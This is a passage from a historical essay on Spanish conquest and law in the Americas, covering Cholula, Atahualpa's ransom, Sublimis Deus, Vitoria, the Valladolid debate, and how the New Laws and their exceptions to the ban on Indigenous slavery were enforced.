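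The Cholulans received the Spaniards with trumpets and drums. According to his letter to the emperor, in Fitch's *Cortes Meets Cholulans* (2004), Cortés then noticed a blocked road, pits, and stones piled on the roofs, and his hosts brought less food every day. A Cholulan woman told his interpreter Malinche that the townspeople were about to attack and that a Mexica army lay nearby. Cortés privately questioned one other resident, who confirmed it. He then invited the city's nobles to a meeting, locked them in a room, and had a gun fired as the signal to attack the crowd in and around his quarters. He wrote that his men killed more than 3,000 people in two hours.

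Bernal Díaz, a soldier who was there, adds a speech by Cortés, translated in Fitch's *Spaniards Attack Cholulans* (2004). In it, Cortés accuses the Cholulans of plotting to eat the Spaniards and announces that "Royal laws command that treason cannot remain unpunished". Treason requires a prior allegiance, which the Cholulans had given a few days earlier, when Cortés told them about his king and they answered that they were happy to obey him. Díaz remarked that they gave it by word of mouth and not before a notary. Cortés used the same reasoning as the Requirement to present an attack on a foreign city as the punishment of disloyal subjects.

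There may have been a plot, but all the evidence here comes from the men who did the killing, and the Tlaxcalans who had warned them about Cholula were the city's enemies. A city with thousands of hostile warriors camped outside might also prepare pits and stones to defend itself. Even if Cortés was right about the danger, he already held the nobles hostage when he gave the signal, and he chose not to use them to bargain.

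Díaz also reports that the Tlaxcalans poured into the city to plunder and take prisoners, and that Cortés and his captains felt pity and stopped them the next day. Their pity may have been sincere, but by then restraint required little sacrifice, and Cortés had good reason to want a functioning city behind him on the road to Tenochtitlan.

### Whose conquest was it?

The Tlaxcalans were much more than auxiliaries. Cortés relates in his *Letter to King Charles I* that, even before they joined him, he went out one evening with his horsemen, 100 Spanish foot soldiers and 700 Indigenous allies from other towns and burned five or six villages. In a single defeat during the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, he lost 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 allies, or at least 25 allies for every Spaniard, according to the letter in Fitch's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (2004). The allies had less armour,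 so their share of the army may have been smaller than their share of the losses, but historians generally think that fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the siege, alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers.

Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives much of the credit to these allies and to disease, and rejects the old story that a few exceptional Spaniards overwhelmed empires. Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk's collection *Indian Conquistadors* (2007) treats the allies as conquerors with their own aims. If these historians are right, there was probably no power gap between the Spaniards and the peoples of central Mexico in 1519. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed his remaining force. The gap opened over the following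 years, as smallpox spread and the Mexica state fell.

### Why the Tlaxcalans did better

The Crown kept Tlaxcala under its own authority instead of letting colonists hold it in encomienda. It issued special ordinances for the Tlaxcalans in 1545 and confirmed honours and exemptions in 1585, when hardly anyone who had fought in 1521 could still have been alive.

The Crown did not abandon the Tlaxcalans after the Mexica were beaten, which is some evidence that its promise to them counted. But the Tlaxcalans were still useful. They fought in later Spanish campaigns, and in 1591 several hundred families moved north to settle the Chichimec frontier. They also learned to press their claims in Spanish legal terms and sent delegations across the Atlantic to do so. Their usefulness probably explains why they got their privileges. It is harder to say why they kept them, since the Crown never had to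 choose between honouring its word and getting something it badly wanted from Tlaxcala.

Other peoples claimed to have helped the Spaniards but got less for it. In 1552 the governor of Tlacopan, a town near Tenochtitlan, wrote to Charles V that his father had welcomed Cortés and sheltered the Spaniards when they fled the capital. He was complaining that the town's encomendero and his wife, a daughter of Moctezuma, were abusing its people and taking their land. *Responding to the Requerimiento* shows that the governor, who had been a baby in 1519, invented his father's speech of welcome. He may have invented the help too, but either way the Spaniards no longer needed soldiers from Tlacopan.

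The villagers whom Ayora roped together had even less to offer the Spaniards. They had no powerful enemy whom the Spaniards wanted to defeat, and they were worth more as captives than as allies. Spanish doctrine did not distinguish them from the Tlaxcalans, since it held that both descended from the same first man and woman.

### Atahualpa's ransom

Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca, in the highlands of Peru, in November 1532 with 168 men. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war and had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. He came into the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Dominican Vicente de Valverde addressed him through an interpreter, probably following the ordinance of 1526, and urged him to submit. When he refused, the Spaniards attacked with horses and guns, killed thousands of his people and took him prisoner, with no Spanish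 deaths.

Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in return for his freedom. Over the following months his subjects delivered enough for the Spaniards to melt down about six tonnes of gold and twelve of silver. Pizarro did not release him. Rumours spread that Atahualpa had secretly ordered an army to attack, and in July 1533, while Hernando de Soto was away looking for this army, Pizarro had him condemned to death. Atahualpa accepted baptism to avoid being burned alive, and his captors strangled him. Soto came back and reported that there was no army.

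The promise to Atahualpa differed from the one to the Tlaxcalans because he had nothing more to offer the Spaniards once the ransom was complete. Before then, killing him would have cost them a fortune. Afterwards he was a danger, because if freed he could have raised an army large enough to destroy them. Few commanders in Pizarro's position would have accepted that risk to keep the promise, but he had made the bargain knowing who his prisoner was.

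Many Spaniards were appalled. Soto protested. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria wrote in 1534 that the news from Peru froze his blood. Las Casas later argued that Spain had no right to the ransom. Charles V told Pizarro that the killing displeased him, particularly because Atahualpa had been a monarch, but he kept the royal fifth of the treasure and later made Pizarro a marquess. When a friar objected to the robbery of the Indians and urged Pizarro to teach them about God, Pizarro answered that he had come to take their wealth.

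The Spaniards then installed Atahualpa's half-brother Manco as ruler, because they needed an Inca whom the population would obey. As they grew more secure, they treated him worse, and Pizarro's brothers imprisoned him and demanded gold. In 1536 Manco escaped and besieged Cuzco with a huge army. The Spaniards held the city, again with the help of Indigenous allies.

### The five questions

1. *Were they recognised as human?* Yes, and in the declaration of war itself. The Spaniards also relied on the listeners' reason, because only people who could understand an order could be guilty of disobeying it.

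2. *What rule protected them?* The Requirement promised liberty and land to those who submitted. From 1526 the written consent of the clergy was supposed to protect the rest from unjust war. Atahualpa had only Pizarro's word.

3. *What did obeying cost?* A captain who persuaded a village to submit gave up the slaves he could have taken by force. The Tlaxcalan privileges cost the colonists the labour of one province among many, and bought the Crown soldiers and settlers. Freeing Atahualpa might have cost Pizarro and his men their lives.

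4. *Who enforced it?* At first the captains themselves, with a notary to record that they had read the words. The clergy could refuse consent after 1526, but Guzmán simply left them behind. The Tlaxcalans came closest to enforcing a promise on their own behalf, because they had an army that the Spaniards wanted on their side.

5. *What happened?* The Mexica and Inca states fell, and Spaniards enslaved many of those who resisted. The Requirement had dropped out of Spain's legal texts by about 1550, according to Hanke, though *Responding to the Requerimiento* dates its abolition to 1558. Martín de Ursúa read it again in 1697, to the king of the Itzá in Guatemala, before a war that devastated them.

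## The Spanish argument over whether conquest was just, 1537 to 1551

While captains were reading the Requirement to empty villages, the Crown was changing its policy on slavery. In August 1530 it forbade colonists to enslave any Indian, even a captive from a just war. In February 1534 it allowed them to take slaves again, except women and children under 14. Bernardino de Minaya, a Dominican prior in Mexico, crossed the Atlantic to get the second order withdrawn. Lillo Castañ (2024), in *La construcción historiográfica de la bula Sublimis Deus (1537)*, traces his journey through letters and a petition that Minaya wrote in old age. García de Loaysa, president of the Council of the Indies, told Minaya that the Indians knew their Christian lessons only as parrots do. Minaya bypassed him and went to Rome, and on 2 June 1537 Pope Paul III issued the bull *Sublimis Deus*.

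### What Paul III declared and what he took back

Paul III argued that God made human beings for eternal life, which they can reach only through faith. He reasoned that nobody sensible sets a goal for someone who has no means of reaching it, so everyone with a human nature must be capable of faith. When Christ told his followers to teach all nations, he therefore meant all of them. Paul III blamed the devil for the contrary opinion, that Christians could treat Indians as brute beasts because they were not Catholics. He ruled that the Indians, and any people whom Christians might discover later, must keep their liberty and property, and that any enslavement of them was void.

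Paul III's argument shows that Indians could become Christians, but he declared that they owned their land without arguing for it. He also did not challenge Spain's rule over them. According to Doctrine of Discovery's *On the Papal Bull, Sublimis Deus*, the most the Indians could hope for was freedom under the Spanish crown.

The penalties were in a companion brief, *Pastorale officium*, which empowered the archbishop of Toledo to excommunicate offenders. Charles V objected that Minaya had obtained both documents without the Council's consent and had so infringed the Crown's rights over the Church in America. On 19 June 1538 Paul III gave way and annulled the brief. That September the empress, who had given Minaya his letter of introduction to the pope, ordered governors in the Indies to seize any copies they found. Loaysa had Minaya confined to a monastery for two years.

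Historians disagree about whether Paul III revoked the bull. Lillo Castañ thinks he revoked both the bull and the brief, while the editor of the bull's English translation finds the record ambiguous. Ngata argues in *Sublimis Deus, Pastorale Officium and Non Indecens Videtur* that Paul annulled only the brief, but that this left the bull without force. Las Casas kept quoting the bull regardless. Either way, the National Library of Medicine's statement that Spain's leaders adopted the decree as policy is hard to reconcile with an order to confiscate it. The emperor was defending his own authority, so his reaction does not prove that colonists feared excommunication. But it did remove the only penalty an outside party had attached to enslaving Indians.

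### Did anyone think the Indians were animals?

Loaysa had relied on another Dominican, Domingo de Betanzos, who gave the Council a memorial in about 1531 or 1532. Its text came to light only in 1998. In it Betanzos called the Indians "beasts" while objecting to a law that let them serve as magistrates and arrest Spaniards. He also wanted to abolish the fines for slapping an Indian or calling him a dog. Elsewhere he wrote that most Indians had the capacity of children of seven or eight, and that God had condemned them all to die for their sins and no law, emperor, pope or angel could save them.

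Betanzos also asked the Crown to divide the Indians among the colonists permanently. Sempat Assadourian (1998), who published the memorial, argues that the prophecy supported this political aim. The prophecy suited the colonists because, if the deaths were God's sentence, nobody there had caused them and no reform could prevent them. On his deathbed in 1549, Betanzos withdrew what he had written and admitted that it might have led Spaniards to do more harm and more killing than they otherwise would have.

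Some historians, including Hanke, have held that a significant number of Spaniards thought the Indians were animals. Gómez Canedo reviewed the evidence in the 1960s, in *¿Hombres o bestias?*, and found no reliable case of anyone of standing who meant this literally. He concluded that the dispute was about capacity, meaning whether Indians could govern themselves or take communion. In discussing Betanzos's retraction, he asked whether beasts can commit sins and suffer God's punishment for them. He had not seen the memorial, but it mostly supports him, since it compares the Indians to seven-year-olds, which does not deny that they are human.

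Gómez Canedo also quotes a 1562 letter by the Franciscan Gerónimo de Mendieta, who found certain Indians so strange that he would have called them another species if the faith did not teach that everyone descends from Adam and Eve. Doctrine led Mendieta to accept them as fellow humans despite his own impressions, but it could not make him feel that they were. Overseers and soldiers, who left far fewer letters, may have felt it even less. Las Casas insisted that colonists called the Indians beasts in order to exploit them. Gómez Canedo suspects him of exaggerating, though he accepts that people probably used the word in heated arguments.

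### Vitoria on who owned America

Francisco de Vitoria, who had been horrified by the news from Peru, held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca. He lectured on the Indians in 1539, and the text is available in English as *The First Relectio*. He first had to explain why he was reopening a matter that the king's advisers had settled. He said that a person in doubt must consult the wise, and that anyone who follows their advice has a safe conscience even if the advice is wrong. This made a favourable opinion very valuable to a king, who could choose whom to ask. Vitoria gave two reasons for reopening the matter. The Indians had not been subject to Spanish law, he said, so lawyers alone could not decide it, and he was not sure the Crown had ever put it to competent theologians.

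He then asked whether the Indians had truly owned their lands before the Spaniards came. They could have lacked ownership only if they were sinners, unbelievers or irrational. Sin and unbelief do not cancel ownership, he argued, since Christians in mortal sin keep their property, as do Jews and Muslims. As for reason, he argued that a being has rights if it can suffer injustice. Driving a wolf off its prey does it no injustice, so the wolf has no rights. But a child can suffer injustice even before it can reason, and so has rights, because it exists for its own sake and not for someone else's use.

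In any case the Indians did reason. They had ordered communities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and trade. Vitoria blamed their apparent stupidity on a poor upbringing and remarked that many Spanish peasants differed little from brutes. From this argument, which Paul III had left out, he concluded that the Indians had owned their lands as fully as any Christian.

Next he rejected seven titles, or legal grounds, by which Spain might claim to rule the Indians. Neither the emperor nor the pope is lord of the world, he argued, so the pope had nothing to give to Spain. Discovery confers a right only to things without an owner, so it supported the Spanish claim no more "than if it had been they who had discovered us". Refusing the Christian faith was no ground for war, and neither were the Indians' sins. Their supposed consent did not count, because they had given it in fear and without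 understanding. Finally, he rejected the claim that God had handed the Indians over for destruction, as he had the Canaanites. Vitoria said that even if God had decided to destroy them, the men who did it would not be innocent, an objection that applies to Betanzos as well as Enciso.

His argument about the pope's title refuted the Requirement. The Spaniards agreed that they could not attack people for rejecting Christ, so it was absurd to attack them for rejecting the pope, Christ's deputy. And a rule that permitted war only against unbelievers who denied the pope's authority would permit war against all unbelievers, since none of them accept it.

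### The titles he allowed

Vitoria then listed seven titles that he thought valid. Spaniards had a natural right to travel among the Indians and trade with them, provided they did no harm, and to take gold or pearls that belonged to nobody if other foreigners were allowed to. They had a right to preach. They could protect converts whose rulers forced them back into idolatry, and the pope could give a largely Christian population a Christian prince. They could rescue innocent people from human sacrifice, even if the victims did not want to be rescued. The Indians could freely choose the king of Spain as their ruler. And Spaniards could fight as allies in somebody else's just war. Vitoria's example was the Tlaxcalans' war against the Mexica.

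An eighth possible justification for Spanish rule was that, if the Indians really could not govern themselves, Spain might take charge of them as an adult takes charge of children. Vitoria would neither affirm this nor condemn it outright, and he added that such rule had to be for the Indians' benefit and not merely for Spanish profit.

The legal scholar Antony Anghie (2005) argues that colonial encounters were central to the making of international law, and he treats Vitoria as an early case. On his reading, which the Indigenous news outlet ICT quotes, Vitoria presents idealised Spanish practices as binding on everyone, so that "Indian resistance to Spanish incursions becomes aggression". In his first list, Vitoria treats the Indians as owners whom nobody may disturb, but in his second he gives them duties as hosts, which they break by trying to keep the Spanish out.

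In a hypothetical case, Spanish ships anchor off a town whose people have heard what happened on Hispaniola. The townspeople order them to leave, which infringes the right to travel. The Spaniards explain that they mean no harm and build a small fort for their own safety, as Vitoria allows. The townspeople attack it. The Spaniards may now defend themselves, and if the attacks continue despite every assurance, they may treat the townspeople as enemies, take captives and replace their rulers. They gain control of the town without relying on the authority of the pope or the emperor, or on the right of discovery.

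Vitoria saw part of the difficulty. He said that people who attack well-armed strangers out of fear have an excuse, and that the Spaniards must then do no more than defend themselves. He also feared that they had gone beyond what the law permitted. Anghie's phrase "limitless war" is therefore too strong for what Vitoria allowed. But Vitoria left the Spaniards to judge when fear no longer excused the Indians, and the Spaniards stood to gain by deciding this early. The right to travel was also reciprocal in form only, because the Mexica had no ships that could reach Spain.

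In November 1539 Charles V wrote to the head of Vitoria's monastery, ordering him to stop the friars from debating the Crown's right to the Indies and to collect whatever they had written about it. Ferdinand had tried to silence the Dominicans of Hispaniola in much the same way in 1512.

### The debate at Valladolid

After Charles V curbed the encomienda in the New Laws of 1542, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda became an able defender of the colonists. He was a royal chronicler and translator of Aristotle who had never been to America. His dialogue *Democrates secundus*, written in the mid-1540s, defended the wars against the Indians as just. Theologians at Salamanca and Alcalá advised against printing it, and Las Casas campaigned against it. In April 1550 Charles V suspended all new conquests until a panel of councillors and theologians had advised him on how to conduct them justly.

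The panel met at Valladolid that August and again in the spring of 1551. Sepúlveda spoke for about three hours, and Las Casas then read from a Latin treatise for five days. The two men did not argue face to face. The theologian Domingo de Soto summarised both cases for his fellow judges and framed the question as whether the king could lawfully make war on the Indians and subject them to his rule before anyone preached to them, in order to make the preaching easier.

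Sepúlveda accepted that the Indians were human but thought this settled very little. He answered the kind of evidence Vitoria had used, their towns and trade, by saying it proved only that they were not bears or monkeys wholly without reason. Ngata, like many people, writes that the debate was about whether Indigenous peoples were human, and Sepúlveda's writings do come close to denying it in places, though. He described the Indians as little men with barely a trace of humanity. Sepúlveda gave four grounds for war.

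#### Inferiority

Aristotle had taught that some people are slaves by nature, with enough reason to follow instructions but not enough to direct their own lives, so that they benefit from having a master. Sepúlveda applied this to the Indians. He thought they were inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults and women to men, and that Spaniards could rule them by force if they refused to submit. As evidence of their inferiority, he cited the ease with which Cortés and a few hundred men had subdued the Mexica, so he was using Spain's greater power to justify its use. He also got the facts wrong, since tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers had fought beside Cortés.

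Sepúlveda recommended that Spain govern the Indians with a mixture of a master's rule and a father's, and relax it as they became more civilised. He did not want colonists to own them as chattels. His position was a form of tutelage, which Vitoria had left open and Betanzos had reached by comparing Indians to children. Tutelage assumes that the ward can learn, but Sepúlveda set no date or test for ending it, and the Spaniards who acted as guardians lived off the Indians' labour.

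Las Casas answered that people used "barbarian" in several senses. It could mean anyone who behaved savagely, and he counted many Spaniards among them. It could also mean people without writing or people who were not Christians. The Indians were barbarians only in these last two senses, neither of which made them natural slaves. Aristotle's natural slaves were solitary, lawless people who lacked the reason to govern themselves, while the Indians had cities, laws and kings. Las Casas held that natural slaves were rare freaks of nature, because God would not have made whole nations defective.

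This reply works only if the Indians were as accomplished as Las Casas said, and it still lets Europeans place the next people they find living without towns in Aristotle's category. Las Casas's second reply covers those people too. He argued that even a true savage is a neighbour whom Christ commands Christians to love, and he was ready to reject Aristotle's teaching where it conflicted with that command.

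#### Sin

The Indians worshipped idols and, according to Sepúlveda, practised cannibalism and sodomy. He regarded these as crimes against nature that Christians could punish, as God had punished the Canaanites.

Las Casas replied that nobody can punish without jurisdiction, and neither the pope nor the king had any over people who had never been Christians. Vitoria had made the same point, arguing that the pope could not even forbid unbelievers to marry their cousins. Las Casas added that God's command about the Canaanites concerned certain nations at a certain time, and Christians could not treat it as a general licence.

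#### Rescue

Sepúlveda's best argument was that the conquest had saved people from human sacrifice. He claimed that the people of New Spain had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year. By his count, Spanish rule had saved 600,000 lives in the thirty years since the conquest, and he did not believe that the whole conquest had killed as many people as a single year of sacrifices.

Las Casas denied the figure and said the true number was not even fifty. He added that the Spaniards had sacrificed more people every year to their beloved goddess, Greed, than the Indians had sacrificed to their gods in a century. Both men were guessing, and Las Casas almost certainly guessed much too low. Sepúlveda's comparison is also lopsided, because it weighs every sacrifice the conquest prevented against only the deaths in the fighting, and leaves out later deaths from labour and hunger.

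Las Casas agreed that everyone has some duty to protect the innocent, but he held that a rescuer must choose the lesser evil. He argued that an army that storms a city to save a few captives will kill many more people who are just as innocent.

He then went much further than Vitoria, and than most of his contemporaries, in defending the good faith of the people who performed the sacrifices. He argued that natural reason teaches people to offer God the best they have, and that nothing is more precious than a human life. People whose laws, priests and elders all approved of sacrifice were therefore making an understandable mistake, and orders from soldiers gave them no reason to change their minds.

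#### Conversion

Sepúlveda argued that missionaries would work faster and more safely among people whom soldiers had already subdued, though he did not propose to baptise anyone by force. He cited the parable in which a host tells his servant to compel guests to come to a feast. He also had the recent example of Luis Cáncer, a friend of Las Casas, who had gone ashore in Florida without soldiers in 1549 and died when the people there attacked him.

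Las Casas argued that war made people hate the religion of those who waged it. He blamed Cáncer's death on earlier Spanish violence along that coast, and said that even if the Indians killed every friar, Spain would gain no right to attack them. He could point to a province of Guatemala where Dominicans had made converts without an army. Neither example proves much, because a single mission can fail or succeed for many reasons, and it is hard to test peaceful preaching in a country that soldiers have already been through.

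### What the recognition was for

Three of Sepúlveda's grounds apply only to human beings. An animal cannot sin, so nobody can punish it for idolatry. People also don't teach animals the gospel or go to war to rescue innocent animals from other animals. People do rule animals on the fourth ground, inferiority, but Sepúlveda's argument from it still required the Indians to have enough reason to obey and to improve.

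This is a serious problem for the Recognition Thesis, the claim that seeing people as human disposes one to treat them humanely. Las Casas and Sepúlveda both accepted that the Indians were human, yet they drew opposite conclusions. Their dispute also supports Manne's point that seeing someone as human means seeing a possible wrongdoer, and suggests that it may also mean seeing a victim to save or a pupil to correct. A defender of the thesis can reply that it holds only other things being equal, and that they were far from equal when colonists wanted labour. The defender could plausibly add that Sepúlveda's need for elaborate excuses suggests that plain killing and robbery troubled Spanish consciences. But the people who benefited from such excuses could easily obtain them. In 1554 the town council of Mexico City, which represented the leading colonists, voted to send Sepúlveda 200 pesos'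 worth of jewels and clothing.

The grounds for force also implied limits on it. A right to rescue sacrificial victims should lapse when the sacrifices stop, and a right to educate people does not include a right to their gold. Anyone who sincerely held these views would be expected to insist on the limits, as Vitoria did when he said that rule over the incapable must serve their interests.

### What the judges decided

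The judges never gave a joint verdict. They dispersed in 1551, and the Council of the Indies spent years asking them for written opinions. Only one such opinion survives, by a Doctor Anaya. He approved of conquest as a way to spread the faith and stop the Indians' sins, provided that the Spaniards undertook it for the good of the Indians and not for gold.

Both sides claimed to have won. Sepúlveda's dialogue did not appear in print in Spain during his lifetime, and the Crown neither adopted his view of the Indians as natural slaves nor accepted that conquest was unjust. Pedro de Valdivia went on fighting in Chile while the suspension was still in force, and in 1556 the Crown permitted new conquests again. For about six years, the most powerful monarch in Europe had forbidden his subjects to conquer anyone in America because he was unsure that it was right. The ban is evidence that the argument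 mattered to him, though he did not enforce it where doing so would have meant giving up a war already under way.

### Las Casas on Spanish rule and African slavery

Las Casas grew more radical with age. At the time of the debate he still accepted that the pope had made the king of Castile a kind of emperor over the Indies, who had to send missionaries and leave the native rulers in place. In his last treatises, in the 1560s, he argued that the pope's grant gave the king no actual power over any people until they freely accepted it. He concluded that since they had not, the Spaniards had to give back what they had taken. He urged Philip II to restore Peru to its Inca ruler, but no one at court acted on this.

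For much of his life, however, Las Casas had been willing to relieve the Indians at the expense of Africans. In 1516 he proposed that colonists who gave up their Indians should have African and other slaves to work the mines instead. He renewed the idea in 1518, when Charles V licensed a courtier to ship 4,000 Africans to the islands. The courtier sold the licence to Genoese merchants for 25,000 ducats. Africans had already been working as slaves on Hispaniola for years, and the Jeronymite friars were also asking for more of them, so Las Casas did not begin the trade. But he made similar requests in 1531 and the early 1540s, long after he had given up his own Indians.

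He never suggested that Africans were less than human. He seems to have assumed that the Portuguese had captured them in just wars, an excuse he rejected when Spaniards used it to justify enslaving Indians. He had travelled with the Spanish armies and knew how they took Indian captives, but he did not ask how the Portuguese took African ones.

Las Casas eventually read Portuguese chronicles of the slave raids on the African coast and changed his mind. In his *History of the Indies*, which he worked on in the 1550s, he wrote that it was as unjust to enslave Africans as to enslave Indians, and for the same reasons. He regretted his advice and was not certain that ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God. His earlier proposals had reached the king within months, but he left instructions not to publish the *History* until forty years after his death, and it was not printed until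 1875.

Paul III also had a boundary of this kind. He extended his ruling to nations that Christians might discover later, but that description did not obviously fit West Africans, whom the Portuguese had been enslaving for almost a century. In 1548 he confirmed that people in Rome could buy and keep slaves.

### The five questions

1. *Were they recognised as human?* Yes, by the pope, by Vitoria and by both sides at Valladolid. Betanzos called them beasts, but he also thought them guilty of sins.

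2. *What rule protected them?* *Sublimis Deus* forbade anyone to enslave or rob them. Vitoria's conclusions had only the authority of a professor. The order of 1550 forbade new conquests but did nothing for peoples already under Spanish rule.

3. *What did obeying cost?* For the Crown, a pause in conquest meant forgoing new territory for a few years while it kept Mexico and Peru. Las Casas's final position would have cost it both. The further a proposal went in that direction, the less notice the Crown took of it.

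4. *Who enforced it?* The pope was the one party outside Spain with a sanction to use, and he gave it up within thirteen months at the emperor's request. After that, enforcement depended on the king, who was also the chief beneficiary of the conquests.

5. *What happened?* Spain kept everything it had taken and resumed its expansion. The Crown did continue to legislate for the Indians, and by the 1550s its courts were freeing some of those whom colonists had enslaved.

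## Spanish protective law in force, 1542 to 1700

By the time the judges met at Valladolid, the Crown had tried to take the colonists' Indians away from them and had partly failed. Charles V signed the New Laws in November 1542, after clergy, nobles and councillors had debated them in front of him and Las Casas had lobbied hard for them. The laws would have ended the encomienda, which most of the leading colonists lived off, within about a generation. They are therefore an unusually direct test of whether a law could protect the weaker side when obeying it was expensive for the stronger side.

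### What the New Laws ordered

*The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's English text, banned enslaving Indians from then on for any reason, including war and rebellion, the two grounds on which the Requirement had relied. Colonists had to release the slaves they already held unless they could show legal title. The high courts (*audiencias*) had to decide such cases quickly and without formalities, and to hire trustworthy advocates for the slaves, paid out of fines.

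Another article dealt with the pearl fisheries off Venezuela, where many Indian and African divers had died. It made taking a free Indian there a capital crime. Slaves could continue diving, but the fishery had to close if the bishop and the judge found no way to prevent the deaths, because the king valued the divers' lives above "the gain which may come to us from the pearls". The Crown was offering to give up its own income to protect Africans as well as Indians, but pearl fishing continued.

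The articles on the encomienda threatened more powerful people. Royal officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals had to surrender their Indians at once, and an official could not keep his by resigning. Colonists with too many Indians would lose some of them, and the text lists nine such men in Mexico, including the explorer Francisco Vázquez de Coronado. Holders could lose all their Indians if they had seriously mistreated them or were among the main culprits in Peru's recent civil war between the followers of Pizarro and of Diego de Almagro. Most of the leading colonists in Peru had fought in that war. Nobody could grant a new encomienda. When a holder died, his Indians would pass to the Crown, and his widow and children could only hope for a pension.

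Indians transferred to the Crown still paid tribute, but to the king. These articles would have both enriched the treasury and freed Indians from private masters, so they do not by themselves show which Charles V wanted more.

### Revolt and repeal

The royal inspector Francisco Tello de Sandoval brought the New Laws to Mexico in 1544. The colonists protested, and the heads of the religious orders, including the Dominicans, took their side. The clergy feared that colonists without Indians would leave, and that the missions would not be safe without the colonists. Viceroy Antonio de Mendoza and Tello agreed to suspend the most contentious articles while a delegation went to Europe to appeal to the emperor.

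In Peru, the new viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, refused at first to suspend any of the New Laws. The encomenderos gathered an army under Gonzalo Pizarro, a half-brother of the conqueror. The judges of Núñez Vela's court arrested him and put him on a ship. When Pizarro marched into Lima, the judges recognised him as governor. Núñez Vela got free and raised troops in the north, but Pizarro's army defeated and killed him near Quito in January 1546.

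In October 1545, three months before the viceroy died, Charles V had conceded the colonists' main demand by repealing the article that ended inheritance. To recover Peru, the Crown sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, who brought no army but could offer pardons and news of the repeal. Enough of Pizarro's men changed sides for Gasca to win in April 1548 with hardly any fighting. He had Pizarro executed and then shared out vacant encomiendas among colonists who had supported the king.

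Much of the New Laws survived. The bans on slavery and on officials holding encomiendas remained in force. In 1549 the Crown also barred encomenderos from taking labour in place of tribute, though many went on doing so. Heirs could inherit an encomienda only for a limited number of lives, so many grants eventually reverted to the Crown. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, dates the end of new grants to 1673. The repealed article therefore took effect after all, but over generations and with many extensions.

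The ban on slavery probably lasted because the most powerful colonists could do without slaves as long as they kept their encomiendas. A few hundred encomenderos controlled Peru's wealth and most of its horses and weapons. Slave owners who had no encomienda were less able to start a war.

### How far the ban on slavery held

The results depended heavily on who was in charge. In Guatemala, Alonso López de Cerrato became president of the high court in 1548, required slave owners to show their titles, and freed most of the colony's Indian slaves within a few years. The settlers hated him for it. Many other officials did nothing, or owned slaves themselves.

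Some slaves whose owners had taken them to Spain sued there for their freedom. One of them, Catalina de Velasco, argued that she was Mexican and therefore free. Her mistress answered that she came from Brazil, where Portugal ruled and the Spanish ban did not apply. With no papers to settle such disputes, judges questioned witnesses who had travelled in America and examined the litigants' appearance. Heath's review of Nancy van Deusen's *Global Indios* reports that the vast majority of these litigants won, which is good evidence that the courts in Castile took the law seriously. But a litigant had to reach a court and find witnesses, which someone in a Mexican mine could rarely do. A Jotwell review of Andrés Reséndez's book on Indigenous slavery reports that many slaves sued but that the laws freed only a small portion of them, because owners and officials invented new names for the same arrangements.

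The Crown itself also made exceptions to the 1542 ban on enslaving Indigenous people. In 1547 it let the colonists of Puerto Rico enslave the Caribs who were raiding their island. In 1556 it authorised the enslavement of the Lacandón in Guatemala, while insisting that this did not alter the New Laws. It did so at the request of Tomás Casillas, a Dominican who had succeeded Las Casas as bishop of Chiapas and once shared his views on slavery. By about 1620, the king or his officials had approved the enslavement of at least fifteen Indigenous peoples, some for life and some for a term of years.

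Colonists obtained these approvals by petition. A town council would collect sworn statements about murders, cannibalism or attacks on churches and send them to the Council of the Indies with a lawyer. When one petition succeeded, others copied its wording. Petitioners also grouped unrelated peoples under one name, such as "Chichimeca" for the nomads of northern Mexico, so that a raid by one band could justify enslaving another. The colonists of Puerto Rico got their 1547 permission extended to more islands and eventually to women.

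The king turned some petitioners down. In 1569 Philip II refused to let slavers sell captives from Brazil in the Spanish Caribbean, since the captives threatened nobody there. He and his councillors could tell a claim of self-defence from plain slave trading, at least when the petition made the difference obvious.

Officials also did not always know what the law was. By the 1560s the Council's registers held more than 10,000 provisions in 200 volumes. At a meeting in 1573–74 about enslaving the Chiriguano, in what is now Bolivia, two judges objected that a law of 1530 had banned Indian slavery. Viceroy Francisco de Toledo replied that he had never seen such a law and did not think it applied outside Mexico and Guatemala. The judges gave in, and nobody in the surviving account appears to have cited the New Laws in reply, though they covered all the Indies.

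These exceptions stayed in the law rather than lapsing like temporary wartime measures. According to *Why Indigenous Slavery Continued in Spanish America after the New Laws*, the general code of 1680 repeated the ban but still made exceptions for Caribs, the Mapuche of Chile and the people of Mindanao in the Philippines.

Nobody knows how many people were enslaved despite the ban. In *The Other Slavery*, an interview with ICT, Reséndez estimates that between 2.5 and 5 million Native Americans became slaves between 1492 and 1900. The Common Reader's *Hidden Servitude* calls this the most comprehensive estimate, but Reséndez calls it very preliminary. It counts people as slaves, even if the law called them something else, if they were moved by force, kept from leaving, threatened with violence and paid little or nothing. It also includes the half-century before the New Laws, the captives of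 other European powers and the period after Spanish rule. Only part of the total can therefore count as a failure of Spanish law, though even a small part would be a great many people.

### The Mapuche

One of the Crown's exceptions applied to the Mapuche, who lived mainly south of the Biobío River in Chile. They had no central government, but their factions allied against invaders. They killed Chile's first governor, Valdivia, in 1553. After a second governor died in an attack in 1598, they destroyed every Spanish town in the south.

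The settlers wanted slavery in response, and some of their best advocates were priests. López Lamerain's *Ecclesiastics and Indigenous Slavery on the Frontier* studies a treatise by Melchor Calderón, treasurer of Santiago's cathedral, which was read aloud there in about 1599. Calderón argued that baptised Mapuche who rebelled had abandoned the faith and deserved punishment, and that as slaves they would live among Christians and could learn it properly. His more practical argument was that the soldiers needed pay and captives would encourage them to fight. Philip III legalised the enslavement of Mapuche rebels in 1608, including boys from the age of ten and a half and girls from nine and a half.

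Recognising the Mapuche as human made their position worse, because only people with souls could be baptised, and Calderón cited their baptism to call them traitors to God as well as to the king. The Requirement had similarly turned strangers into disobedient subjects.

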